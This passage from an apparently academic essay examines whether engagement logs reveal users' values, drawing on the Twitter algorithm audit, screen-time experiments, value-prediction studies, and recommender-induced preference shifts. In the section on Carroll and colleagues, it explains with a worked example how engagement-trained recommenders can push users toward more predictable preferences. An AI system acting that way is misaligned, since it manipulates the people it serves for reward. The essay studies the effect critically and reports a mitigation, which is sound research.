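The audit measured a system that X has since replaced. According to Milli and colleagues, Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that the formula published that year gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as marking a tweet "not interested". If the formula had the same weighting in February, the algorithm favoured angry political tweets despite this precaution.

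The transformer that X now uses still ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement. X announced in January 2026 that it had adapted this transformer from xAI's language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*.

X has also been giving predicted rejection more weight. According to Mick, it increased the penalty for "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026. By then, muting the author had a weight of −58.8, while opening a post and staying for at least ten seconds had a weight of 0.385. X had also started checking whether posts were labelled as fishing for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for the replies it is likely to attract, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had switched on this final step.

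These changes may have narrowed the gap that Milli and colleagues found, but we can't tell from the weights alone. Someone who reads furious posts to the end, regrets it and never taps a button gives the model no examples of rejection to learn from. X's former head of product was still describing a problem with ragebait in August 2026, well after the company had adopted the new system.

### People who limit their own use

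People in the phone experiment that Étienne Brown cites could act on what they wanted, whereas participants in the Twitter audit only had to say it. For that experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Everyone installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

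Some randomly chosen participants could also use the app to set a daily time limit for each of these services. A new limit took effect the next day, and when time ran out people usually couldn't override it immediately. In this group, 78 per cent set and kept binding limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks.

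In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid randomly chosen participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants reduced their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the services 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests that heavy use is partly a habit, since using the services less for a while made it easier to keep using them less.

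Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the six services for 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31 per cent. That is more than twice the measured effect of the limits, because the model also includes the long-run effect of breaking a habit, which the experiment was too short to observe. They define a self-control problem as using a service more than you would have chosen in advance. The estimate therefore gives priority to what people would choose in advance over what they choose in the moment, much as Kleinberg and colleagues give priority to the reflective self.

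*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports large differences between people. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13 per cent. When asked about their phone use in general, about 42 per cent did not want to change it, while about 40 per cent wanted to reduce it by more than a fifth. Viewing time may therefore be a fairly good guide to how some people want to spend their evenings and a very poor guide for others, and an engineer who corrected everyone's data by 31 per cent would be wrong about most of them.

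People can also value something they use too much. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems on social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year, and they put the value people get from individual platforms at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Reducing use also improved wellbeing less than we might expect if the time were simply wasted. The payments improved a general measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, and the limits had no clear effect. In a related experiment published in 2025, people who stayed off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks improved by about 0.05 standard deviations.

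The experiment also bears on an assumption in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, that users can estimate how much good a visit will do them. People in the control group repeatedly underestimated their future use of the six services by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The error is only about 4 per cent, but an error in this direction would lead people to keep returning to a feed slightly past the point where the model predicts they will quit.

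These figures may be out of date because Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment at the start of the coronavirus pandemic and before short videos took over many feeds. They think such videos may be among the most engaging features of social media, so the problem could be larger now. Their participants were also volunteers and not typical of American adults, although adjusting for demographic differences made the estimated self-control problems larger.

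### Young adults and their news feeds

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the news posts young people respond to with those they say they want. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts, with a timer on the screen and instructions to react instinctively. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed.

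Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with them significantly more. Some described the same experience on real platforms. One had liked a post about a conspiracy theory and was then shown many similar posts that they didn't want.

The researchers interviewed 20 people chosen because their two sets of responses differed, so this sample provides no evidence of how common such gaps are. Nor do the recruitment figures show that gaps are common, although 34 of the 38 eligible people who took the test had one. The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with a low-quality kind of post to which they had given one coin or none. Ten coins divided evenly among eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person who wanted a bit of everything could easily meet this definition. People also had to hurry in one task but not the other, which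 would tend to produce differences whatever they valued.

In the interviews, participants imagined designing a recommender. Each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and arranged fifteen posts into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues then showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement the posts had originally received on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled this ranking even less than random orderings did. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy as something the feed should provide, and only five mentioned entertainment.

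Four participants, however, produced feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so deliberately, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable. An engineer who saw only the posts they chose would never have guessed that they cared about accuracy. People need information as well as time to form considered preferences, and a survey that asks them to pick posts may not give them that information.

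### Why people's answers may be wrong

People who describe what they want may give the answer that makes them look good, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. For example, few people like to tell a researcher that they enjoy watching strangers insult each other. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce this bias, since participants did not have to reveal their own tastes. But what people think would be good for someone else may differ from what they value for themselves, as when a parent feeds the children vegetables but prefers pizza.

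The two studies of news and politics suggest that it matters whether people are choosing for themselves or for someone else. Participants who built feeds for a fictional user included a mixture of political sources, and several said that the user ought to see both sides. Milli and colleagues asked people to rate tweets for themselves, then assembled a feed for each participant from the ten tweets that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from leaving out tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the participant's own side and about as much towards the other side. The studies used different posts and very different numbers of people, so the difference in results may have other causes. But people may well recommend a balance of political news that they don't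 want for themselves.

This result also helps to show how far social desirability could explain the Twitter audit. Each participant rated both sets of tweets, so a general habit of giving favourable answers would affect both equally and cancel out. Reluctance to admit an interest in angry tweets would not cancel out, because the algorithm's tweets were angrier, so it could account for some of the low ratings of its political tweets. But participants trying to look tolerant should also have rejected tweets that attacked the other side, and they did not do so consistently. At least some of them seem to have said what they wanted, even when it was unflattering.

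A survey answer may not be a considered one, though. Agan and colleagues suggested that algorithms favour people's own group because they learn from hasty behaviour. In the audit, users favoured their own political side when they had time to answer, so their partisanship may be deliberate. On the endorsement view, it could even be one of their values.

Another problem is that survey questions are usually hypothetical. Participants in the audit could have said they wanted to see all twenty tweets, or none, and their feeds would not have changed. In real life, time in an evening is limited, so watching more documentaries means watching fewer comedies. The coins used by Kim and colleagues forced people to choose between kinds of post, but spending a coin on a science article is much easier than reading it. The questions can also be vague. Someone who says they want more "tweets like this" may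 mean the topic, the author or the joke.

Self-reports also depend on when people make them. One of Kim and colleagues' participants remarked that people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. A nurse who answers a survey on her day off may say that she wants serious journalism, forgetting how welcome a funny video is after a night shift. If she answered just after an hour of watching such videos, she might be too hard on herself. Gary Watson's cool moment is meant to free people from passing temptations, but it may also lead them to overlook needs that they feel only when they are tired or lonely.

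These problems mean that when survey answers differ from logged behaviour, we can't assume the survey is right. But they don't show that we should trust behaviour instead. The behaviour in Kim and colleagues' mock feed also comes from a single moment, and a hurried minute of scrolling is a worse time to judge what matters than a survey is.

### Telling a real conflict from a reporting error

Suppose someone spends two hours a day on an app and says they would like to spend one. They may be conflicted, wanting both to keep watching and to stop. They may have misreported what they want because one hour sounds more respectable. Or the log may overstate their use because the app kept playing after they left the room. A more accurate log would help in the last case, but asking the same question again would not reveal whether they misreported.

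Researchers can learn more by giving people a chance to act on their answers at some cost. The phone experiment did this:

| Test | If people are really in conflict | If they only say that they want to cut down | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer limits that are hard to override | Many set limits and keep them | Few do, or they soon give up | 78 per cent set binding limits and continued using them |
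| Ask them to give up money for the limits | They give some up | They keep the money | They were willing to give up $4.20 on average |
| Compare answers with actions | People who report more self-control problems use the limits more | The two are unrelated | The two were strongly correlated |

Participants may still have set limits to please the researchers or by mistake, as other economists have found people sometimes do when they sign up for commitment schemes. Allcott and colleagues reply that those economists studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants set limits repeatedly and lived with them for twelve weeks. They also got a larger estimate of people's self-control problems when they based it on how much people valued payments for cutting down. About a quarter of participants said they valued the payment scheme above a fixed sum because they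 wanted an incentive to use their phones less.

These are good replies, but the sceptic may be partly right. About 42 per cent of participants had said that they didn't want to change their phone use. If 78 per cent of those offered limits set binding ones, at least a fifth of them must have done so without having said that they wanted to cut down. Some may have wanted to use one app less but not their phone as a whole, and others may have set loose limits as a safeguard. But the surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. The guidance is less likely to explain why people kept their limits, since they could have relaxed them for the next day at any time, and by the end they had plenty of experience of losing access in the middle of an evening.

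Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tests that platforms could run themselves. In the worked example, both the moreish feed and the more interesting feed led to sessions of six items. If a platform added breaks that gave the reflective self a chance to step in, p might fall from 0.5 to 0.2 in the moreish feed, which would shorten sessions to 5.25 items and raise the benefit from 1.5 to 2.25. In the more interesting feed, p is already 0, so users would mostly carry on after a break. Engineers could therefore tell the two feeds apart by how many people left at a break, without surveying users. The test would fail if the break were annoying enough to make people leave a feed they wholeheartedly endorsed.

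Autoplay allows the opposite test, because it makes it harder for people to stop and reflect on whether to keep watching. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that introduces autoplay and finds that people watch far more celebrity gossip but only slightly more science. The platform could reasonably infer that the gossip is more moreish.

Engineers could also count how many people come back. So far W has been 1 for everyone, but some people have better alternatives than others. With v at 1.5, the more interesting feed is worth opening for anyone whose W is below 1.5, while the moreish feed is worth opening only if W is below 1.25. Switching to the moreish feed would therefore drive away people whose W is between 1.25 and 1.5, even as those who remained stayed longer. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors would suggest that the platform was keeping people against their better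 judgment. This evidence also comes entirely from behaviour, which suggests that logs can sometimes reveal a conflict between what people do and what they would choose on reflection.

These tests concern how much time people spend, while the Twitter audit concerned what they see. A researcher could adapt the phone experiment by offering users a filter for angry political posts and checking whether those who said they didn't want such posts switched it on. If some later switched it off, they might have given in to temptation, or they might have missed the posts and realised that their first answer was wrong. Delaying every change to the filter by a day, as the phone experiment did with its limits, would make temptation a less likely explanation, because someone who chooses a day ahead to see angry posts probably wants to see them.

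## Whether values can be predicted from behavioural traces

Time limits and filters can show that people want less of something, but not whether they care about equality, tradition or success. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to predict such values from what people like, browse, install and write, usually checking the predictions against questionnaire answers. A correct prediction would not show that the behaviour expresses the value, but if behavioural data could not even predict what people say they value, it would be much harder to treat it as evidence of values.

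### Two questionnaires

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values that people in many cultures share but rank differently: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). A later version of his theory has nineteen. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, usually from 1 to 6. One sample item in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) begins, "It is important to her to be rich."

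Some respondents give high ratings to almost everything. Researchers therefore average a respondent's ratings for each value and subtract the average of all their ratings, as in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which uses answers from 959 Americans. A respondent whose ratings average 5 for tradition and 5.2 overall gets a tradition score of −0.2, while one whose ratings average 4 for tradition and 3.1 overall gets 0.9. The second respondent scores higher despite rating tradition lower, because the scores measure how people rank their values rather than how strongly they hold them.

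The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 items about five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often combine care and fairness into an "individualising" score, and the other three into a "binding" score.

The two questionnaires suit different views of what values are. In Schwartz's portraits, respondents rate how much they resemble a described person, such as a woman who wants to be rich. Someone can say they resemble her and wish they didn't, so the portraits measure self-ascription more than endorsement. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) told participants to answer as they were, not as they would like to be. The moral foundations items come closer to measuring endorsement. Neither questionnaire measures moral identity, because a person can score high on care without thinking of it as central to who they are.

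### What the scores mean

Some researchers report the correlation between predictions and questionnaire scores. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of variation they have in common, so a correlation of 0.40 means they share 16 per cent, as *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out.

Others divide people at the median into a high half and a low half, and report a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that the model ranks a random person from the high half above a random person from the low half, so guessing scores 0.5. If predictions and questionnaire scores follow bell curves, a correlation of r corresponds to:

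AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

A correlation of 0.40 then gives an AUROC of about 0.68, which means that the model ranks roughly two pairs in three correctly.

People's own answers also vary over time. *Predicting subjective well-being in a high-risk sample* describes a study that predicted life satisfaction from Facebook likes. The predictions correlated with people's questionnaire scores at only 0.17, but when people answered the same questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.44, so the prediction is less weak than 0.17 alone suggests.

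### Likes, websites and apps

Much of the early work predicted personality. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues used Facebook likes to predict the "Big Five" traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell then studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire (*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, 2015). Predictions from likes correlated with the volunteers' answers at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends.

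These well-known results are about personality traits, which are different from values. Two equally outgoing people may disagree about whether wealth or equality matters more. Youyou and colleagues also tried to predict Schwartz's values, but reported the results only in a supplement. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) reports that the scores were low.

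Kalimeri and colleagues made a more thorough attempt. They recruited 7,633 American adults, who answered both questionnaires and shared a month of data, either from desktop browsing (5,008 people) or from phone browsing and app use (2,625 people). The researchers trained a separate model for each trait and tested it on people left out of its training data. The table gives their best AUROC for each trait and, for comparison, the 2013 personality results, converted with the formula above.

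| Predicted trait | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 |
| Age (over or under 49) | 0.86 |
| Party (Democrat or Republican) | 0.70 |
| Personality, from Facebook likes | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Moral foundations | 0.58 (fairness) to 0.67 (purity) |
| Schwartz's ten values | 0.56 (benevolence) to 0.62 (universalism) |

The models predicted values worse than almost anything else. By the same formula, the scores for the ten values correspond to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.27, so the predictions accounted for at most 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

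Unreliable questionnaires explain little of the models' low scores. People answered the achievement items very consistently (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet the best model for achievement scored only 0.59. Kalimeri and colleagues suggest that people express their morals subtly and only on certain occasions, which a month of browsing may not include. Their data also showed only which sites people visited, not which pages, so someone reading about famine relief on Wikipedia looked the same as someone reading about sports cars there.

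### Conversations and reviews

Kalimeri and colleagues cite a 2014 study that predicted Schwartz's broader groups of values from the words people used on social media. Its scores, from 0.56 to 0.61, were no better than those from browsing, even though people often mention their reasons when they write.

Yun and colleagues had 20 people chat for about a month with an AI companion that had not been told to find out about their values. A language model then read each person's chats and answered Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire on their behalf. Its answers matched the person's own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing on the six-point scale would be exactly right about 17 per cent of the time and within one point at most half the time. Always answering 4 could come within one point more often than random guessing, because 3, 4 and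 5 are all within one point of it.

The researchers also report a correlation of about 0.58, but they calculated it after aggregating the answers by value. A model could achieve some of this by predicting that everyone ranks kindness above power, as most people do. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues obtained for personality, and 20 people are too few to show that language models have solved the problem.

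The model also tended to assign low importance to values that a person had not mentioned. One man had rated the security of his country at 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. Recommenders face the same difficulty with values that people have had no chance to act on in the app.

People may also show different values to different people. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a language model to rate the values that 18 people expressed in 79 chat histories with friends, family and colleagues. Before seeing the results, participants said whether they showed more of a given value in one relationship than in another. Excluding neutral answers, 71.2 per cent of their judgements matched the model's, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The questions covered only the largest differences the model had found, so agreement would probably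 be lower on smaller ones. Still, if someone defers to her mother and argues with her colleagues, a log of either relationship alone would give a misleading picture of her values in general.

Doting's master's thesis from Delft, *On the Same Page?* (2026), studied whether recommendations already match people's values. Doting used a dictionary that links about 1,080 English words to Schwartz's values to analyse readers' Goodreads reviews and the descriptions of books that four recommenders suggested to them. The values in the descriptions matched those in the reviews weakly but positively, although the recommenders had no information about values. Giving the recommenders the readers' value profiles improved the match, which is to be expected because the same profiles were then used to evaluate the results.

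But the readers had not completed a values questionnaire, so the match may have little to do with what they value. A fan of war novels will probably write about power and security in reviews, and the descriptions of other war novels will mention them too. Doting ignored words from book titles in one check, but reviewers also use words that describe the plot. In a preliminary test on poetry reviews, readers' value scores in one year correlated with their scores in another at only 0.08 on average. The correlation rose to about the level in earlier research, 0.32, when Doting included only people with at least four reviews a year. Even these more stable scores could reflect a lasting taste for certain subjects.

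### Predicting the group instead of the person

Some of the best predictors in Kalimeri and colleagues' study have an obvious connection to what they predict. People who used a Bible app tended to score higher on purity, and visitors to the petition site change.org tended to score higher on care and fairness. But Snapchat was among the best predictors of a low score on "conservation", which combines security, conformity and tradition. Sending disappearing photos doesn't obviously express a lack of respect for tradition. Snapchat use was also a strong sign that someone was under 25, so it may have predicted low conservation scores only because it indicated age.

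A model that detects only age could match the best AUROC that Kalimeri and colleagues obtained for tradition, 0.60, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the people in a study are over 50, and 60 per cent of them are in the high half for tradition, compared with 40 per cent of younger people. The model ranks every older person above every younger one. If we pick one person from the high half and one from the low half, there is a 36 per cent chance that the first is older and the second younger, in which case the model ranks them correctly. There is a 48 per cent chance that they are in the same age group, in which case the model orders them at random and is right half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, even though it cannot distinguish more traditional people from less traditional people within an age group.

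Owen King objects on moral grounds to attributing aims to people in this way. The factual problem is that such a model captures only what people of a certain age, place or party tend to value, which basic demographic data would also predict.

In *Modelling Moral Traits with Music Listening Preferences and Demographics*, Preniqi, Kalimeri and Saitis (2021) predicted the moral foundations of 1,062 Canadians from how much they said they liked 13 kinds of music. Music alone gave an AUROC of 0.67 for the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) and 0.55 for the individualising ones. Adding age and gender raised these to 0.71 and 0.59. *More Than Words* (2022), a study of music and song lyrics, also found the individualising foundations harder to predict. The binding foundations may be easier to predict because they are more closely tied to religion and politics, which clearly show in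 people's tastes.

Demographic details improved the predictions very little, and Preniqi and colleagues conclude from this that people instinctively express their moral values through music. This doesn't follow. Older people in the study liked country music more and hip-hop much less, so a model given someone's musical tastes already had some information about their age. The researchers never tested a model that used only demographic details, so we can't tell how much music adds to them. The two strongest predictors overall were age and a liking for Christian music, which is a fairly good sign of church membership.

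### Checking self-reports against self-reports

Even if a model predicted everyone's questionnaire answers almost perfectly, including among people of the same age and background, it would not show that behaviour is a better guide to values than asking people. The researchers treat people's own answers as correct, so whenever a prediction from the log differs from an answer, they count the prediction as wrong. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would probably have agreed on a questionnaire that people should obey the law. If a model had inferred from his conduct that he cared more about Jim, the researchers would have counted that as an error.

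In a blind comparison in Yun and colleagues' study, 75 per cent of participants thought a chart of their own questionnaire answers represented their values better than the model's chart, but 25 per cent preferred the model's. One of them realised that she had misread some questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. A third participant had rated caring for nature at 5, while the model gave it 2. She saw some merit in the model's rating because she cared about nature but did little for it. Her own rating may still be right on the endorsement view, but someone who holds the conduct view might prefer the model's.

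But a participant's agreement with the model does not prove the model right either. The man the model rated as indifferent to national security read its explanation, began to doubt his own answer, and decided he just didn't think about the subject. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Asking other people to judge doesn't solve the problem either. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labelled the values expressed in 5,211 social media posts, and they often disagreed about the same post. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) looked for everyday acts that go with each value, but participants reported their own acts. Someone who likes to think of themselves as generous may overstate both how much they value generosity and how often they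 give.

The same assumption can make recommenders look worse than they are. Doting describes an experiment in which people stated their value priorities and a language model reordered their social media feeds to match. The new order barely correlated with the engagement-based order (rank correlation 0.06), so the two feeds put only about 53 in 100 pairs of posts in the same order. Doting presents this as a sign that engagement does not reflect what users want to see. That conclusion holds only if people's stated priorities are accurate and the language model applied them correctly.

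Youyou and colleagues partly avoided this problem for personality by also comparing how well computer judgments and people's own ratings predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer judgments predicted some of these outcomes better, so a log can contain information about people that their own answers leave out. But predicting who smokes or takes drugs doesn't show what they value, as Frankfurt's three addicts illustrate.

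### A fairer test

It would be better to predict choices that involve giving something up and that people later stand by. To find out who values protecting nature, for example, researchers could collect six months of viewing data from each participant, along with questionnaire answers and details such as age, income, location and political party. They could then give everyone $50 to keep or donate to a conservation charity, and separately invite them to spend a Saturday clearing a riverbank. Using more than one kind of choice matters because giving up $50 is easier for a rich person, and giving up a Saturday is easier for someone without children.

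A month later, the researchers would let participants take back their donation, or make one if they hadn't. Letting them change their choice is better than asking them to explain it, since people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended choices they had never made. Some might leave a donation in place out of embarrassment, so participants should be able to change their choice privately.

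The researchers would first predict the final choices from demographic details alone, then add the questionnaire answers, and then the viewing data. If the viewing data improved predictions among people of the same age, income, place and party, it would contain information about individuals. If it also improved predictions that already used the questionnaire answers, it would contain information missing from people's descriptions of themselves. None of the studies that test predictions against questionnaire answers could produce that result.

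Someone who holds the conduct view could object to counting only choices that people stand by, because that would exclude Huck's choice to protect Jim, which he thought was wrong. Researchers could answer this by also reporting results for the original choices. If viewing data predicted who gave money but not who was still happy a month later to have given it, the model would have detected generous impulses that people did not stand behind, according to the endorsement view. According to the conduct view, it might have detected a real concern for nature, provided that the same people also turned up at the riverbank.

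## Whether recommenders create the preferences they infer

A study that compared six months of viewing with later donations would assume that people's values stay much the same while researchers record what they watch. The four views of value disagree about what counts as a value, but each similarly assumes that the person already has values that the log can reflect.

Suppose a log from June shows that a user watched plenty of true crime and almost no gardening. An engineer would naturally infer that the user prefers true crime, but there are other possible explanations:

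- The feed offered hardly any gardening, so the log mostly reflects exposure.
- The user preferred gardening in January, but months of true crime changed what they want. This is a preference shift.
- The user still prefers gardening but avoids clicking on it, because the last click filled the feed with lawnmowers. This is strategic behaviour.

The engineer's inference is unfounded in the first case, true in the second, partly because of the recommender's influence, and false in the third.

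### What people had no chance to choose

Engineers can allow for unequal exposure by calculating the share of recommended videos that a user finishes on each topic. If a user finishes 27 of 90 true crime videos and 8 of 10 gardening videos, the totals suggest a preference for true crime, but the completion rates of 30 and 80 per cent suggest a preference for gardening. Engineers cannot calculate a rate for gardening if the feed never shows it.

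A recommender that seldom shows a kind of video collects little evidence of interest in it, so it can miss that interest for a long time. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that seems to have broken such a loop by accident. In 2022 a Chinese short-video platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the platform raised the clips' scores between one and five in the morning, stopping for each user once they had received one clip. About 18 per cent of this group received a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and its overall use by 2.18 per cent. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

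Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. When these users reacted to the clips, the system had new evidence of their interest and showed them more celebrity content. If so, these users' earlier logs reflected what the feed had shown them more than their own tastes. The campaign might instead have created a taste for celebrities. One clip of under thirty seconds seems too little to do that, but the extra celebrity videos in the following weeks are more likely to have done so. The lasting increase may therefore combine an old interest with a new one.

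Limited exposure can also stop people from learning what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who discovers what she likes only by trying things, while a provider decides what she can try. What she learns depends on which features vary together in her experience. If every Welsh-language programme on a platform is a crime drama, a viewer who enjoys them may not know whether she likes the language or the genre, in which case asking her would not help.

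Platforms can measure how much viewing depends on what they display, at least on average, by varying the display at random. In a Netflix experiment described in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), eight groups of about a million users each saw more of one category, such as television series, for five weeks. A log of varied choices does not show that those choices were independent of what was displayed. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), recommenders can widen the range of things each person tries while concentrating overall demand on fewer items.

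### Why training can favour predictable users

Some platforms train recommenders to increase engagement over a long period, usually through the trial and error of reinforcement learning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that this gives such systems an incentive to change what users want. The reasoning goes as follows:

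1. The reward is total engagement over the whole period, so it includes engagement that depends on what users will want later.
2. What the feed shows now affects what they will want later.
3. Some preferences lead to more engagement than others. The platform may have more videos that satisfy them, users may feel them more strongly, or they may make users' choices easier to predict.
4. Recommendations that move users towards these preferences can therefore earn more reward in the long run, even if they lose some engagement at first.
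5. Training makes the system repeat whatever earned more reward.

Nobody has to intend this result, and the system does not need any concept of a preference.

Suppose a user likes comedies and documentaries equally and chooses between them on a whim. A recommender that guesses which to offer is right half the time, so it averages 0.5 points an evening. Suppose also, with invented figures, that offering only comedies for ten evenings would irritate the user and score just 0.3 points an evening, but would leave them wanting comedy almost every night, which would score 0.9 an evening from then on. Over ten evenings, changing the user scores 3 points and leaving them alone scores 5. Over thirty evenings, the totals are 21 and 15. The recommender can get this higher total without the user enjoying comedy any more than before, because their choices have become easier to guess.

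Carroll and colleagues tested their argument on simulated users programmed to drift towards preferences that the feed could satisfy more easily, and to choose more predictably when they had certain preferences. A recommender trained for long-run engagement drew users away from their original preferences and concentrated their preferences in one region. A recommender trained only for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser extent, so ignoring long-run engagement did not solve the problem.

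To estimate such shifts before a company releases a new recommender, Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. The network inferred the users' preferences and forecast how a different recommender would change them. To discourage unwanted shifts, the researchers also rewarded a recommender for choosing items that suited three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their original ones, and those they would have developed with a random feed. The researchers call the shifts that occur with a random feed "natural". The table shows how well each recommender's items suited each set of preferences, with higher scores being better.

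| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The forecasts were good enough to rank the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but they relied on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices, and nobody knows what that rule is for real people. The researchers also set up the simulation so that the recommender would benefit from changing users' preferences, and they acknowledge that this may not be true of every real platform.

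*SimUSER* (2025) reports a related effect, also in simulation. Fifty users played by language models saw only action and horror films and began to rate these genres more highly, particularly after more than twenty pages of recommendations. This may mean only that language models can imitate a familiar human tendency.

### What a feed changed in people

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feeds change people. In a 2023 field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 7.4 percentage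 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. They also became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effects last because people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced to them. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

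Following an account is fairly deliberate, so an engineer would usually take it as good evidence of a preference. In this experiment, the algorithm caused some of the follows. Exposure alone could explain that, if people were finding accounts they would always have liked. But their opinions changed too, which suggests that the feed affected the people themselves as well as which accounts they came across. It may not have affected their values. People can change their minds about a war because they have read new claims about it, and the experiment had no detectable effect on which party participants supported or how they felt about the other side. It also did not test whether making users more predictable benefited X's algorithm.

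### Users who try to steer the feed

Users can also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who listened to randomly selected songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4.

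The researchers had also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The rest believed the study was about the general public's taste in music. People expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, perhaps because they were giving up some enjoyment to teach the system faster.

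These results show that the same person might leave different logs under different algorithms, even if their taste in music stayed the same. They do not show that people were misleading the system, since someone who learns that likes matter may just take more trouble to report honest ones. The clearest evidence of misleading signals comes from the survey afterwards. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Others said they used private browsing, or avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their recommendations. About 47 per cent reported steering their recommendations on real platforms, but this figure is rough, because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied widely.

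A strategic signal can reveal something that an honest one would not. Someone might skip a song they enjoy because they don't want to become a person who listens to it all day. That skip is poor evidence of their taste but good evidence of a second-order desire. However, the log does not distinguish it from a skip by someone who dislikes the song.

Some users try to influence other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, 32 of whom said they had interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. On TikTok, for example, groups of readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses.

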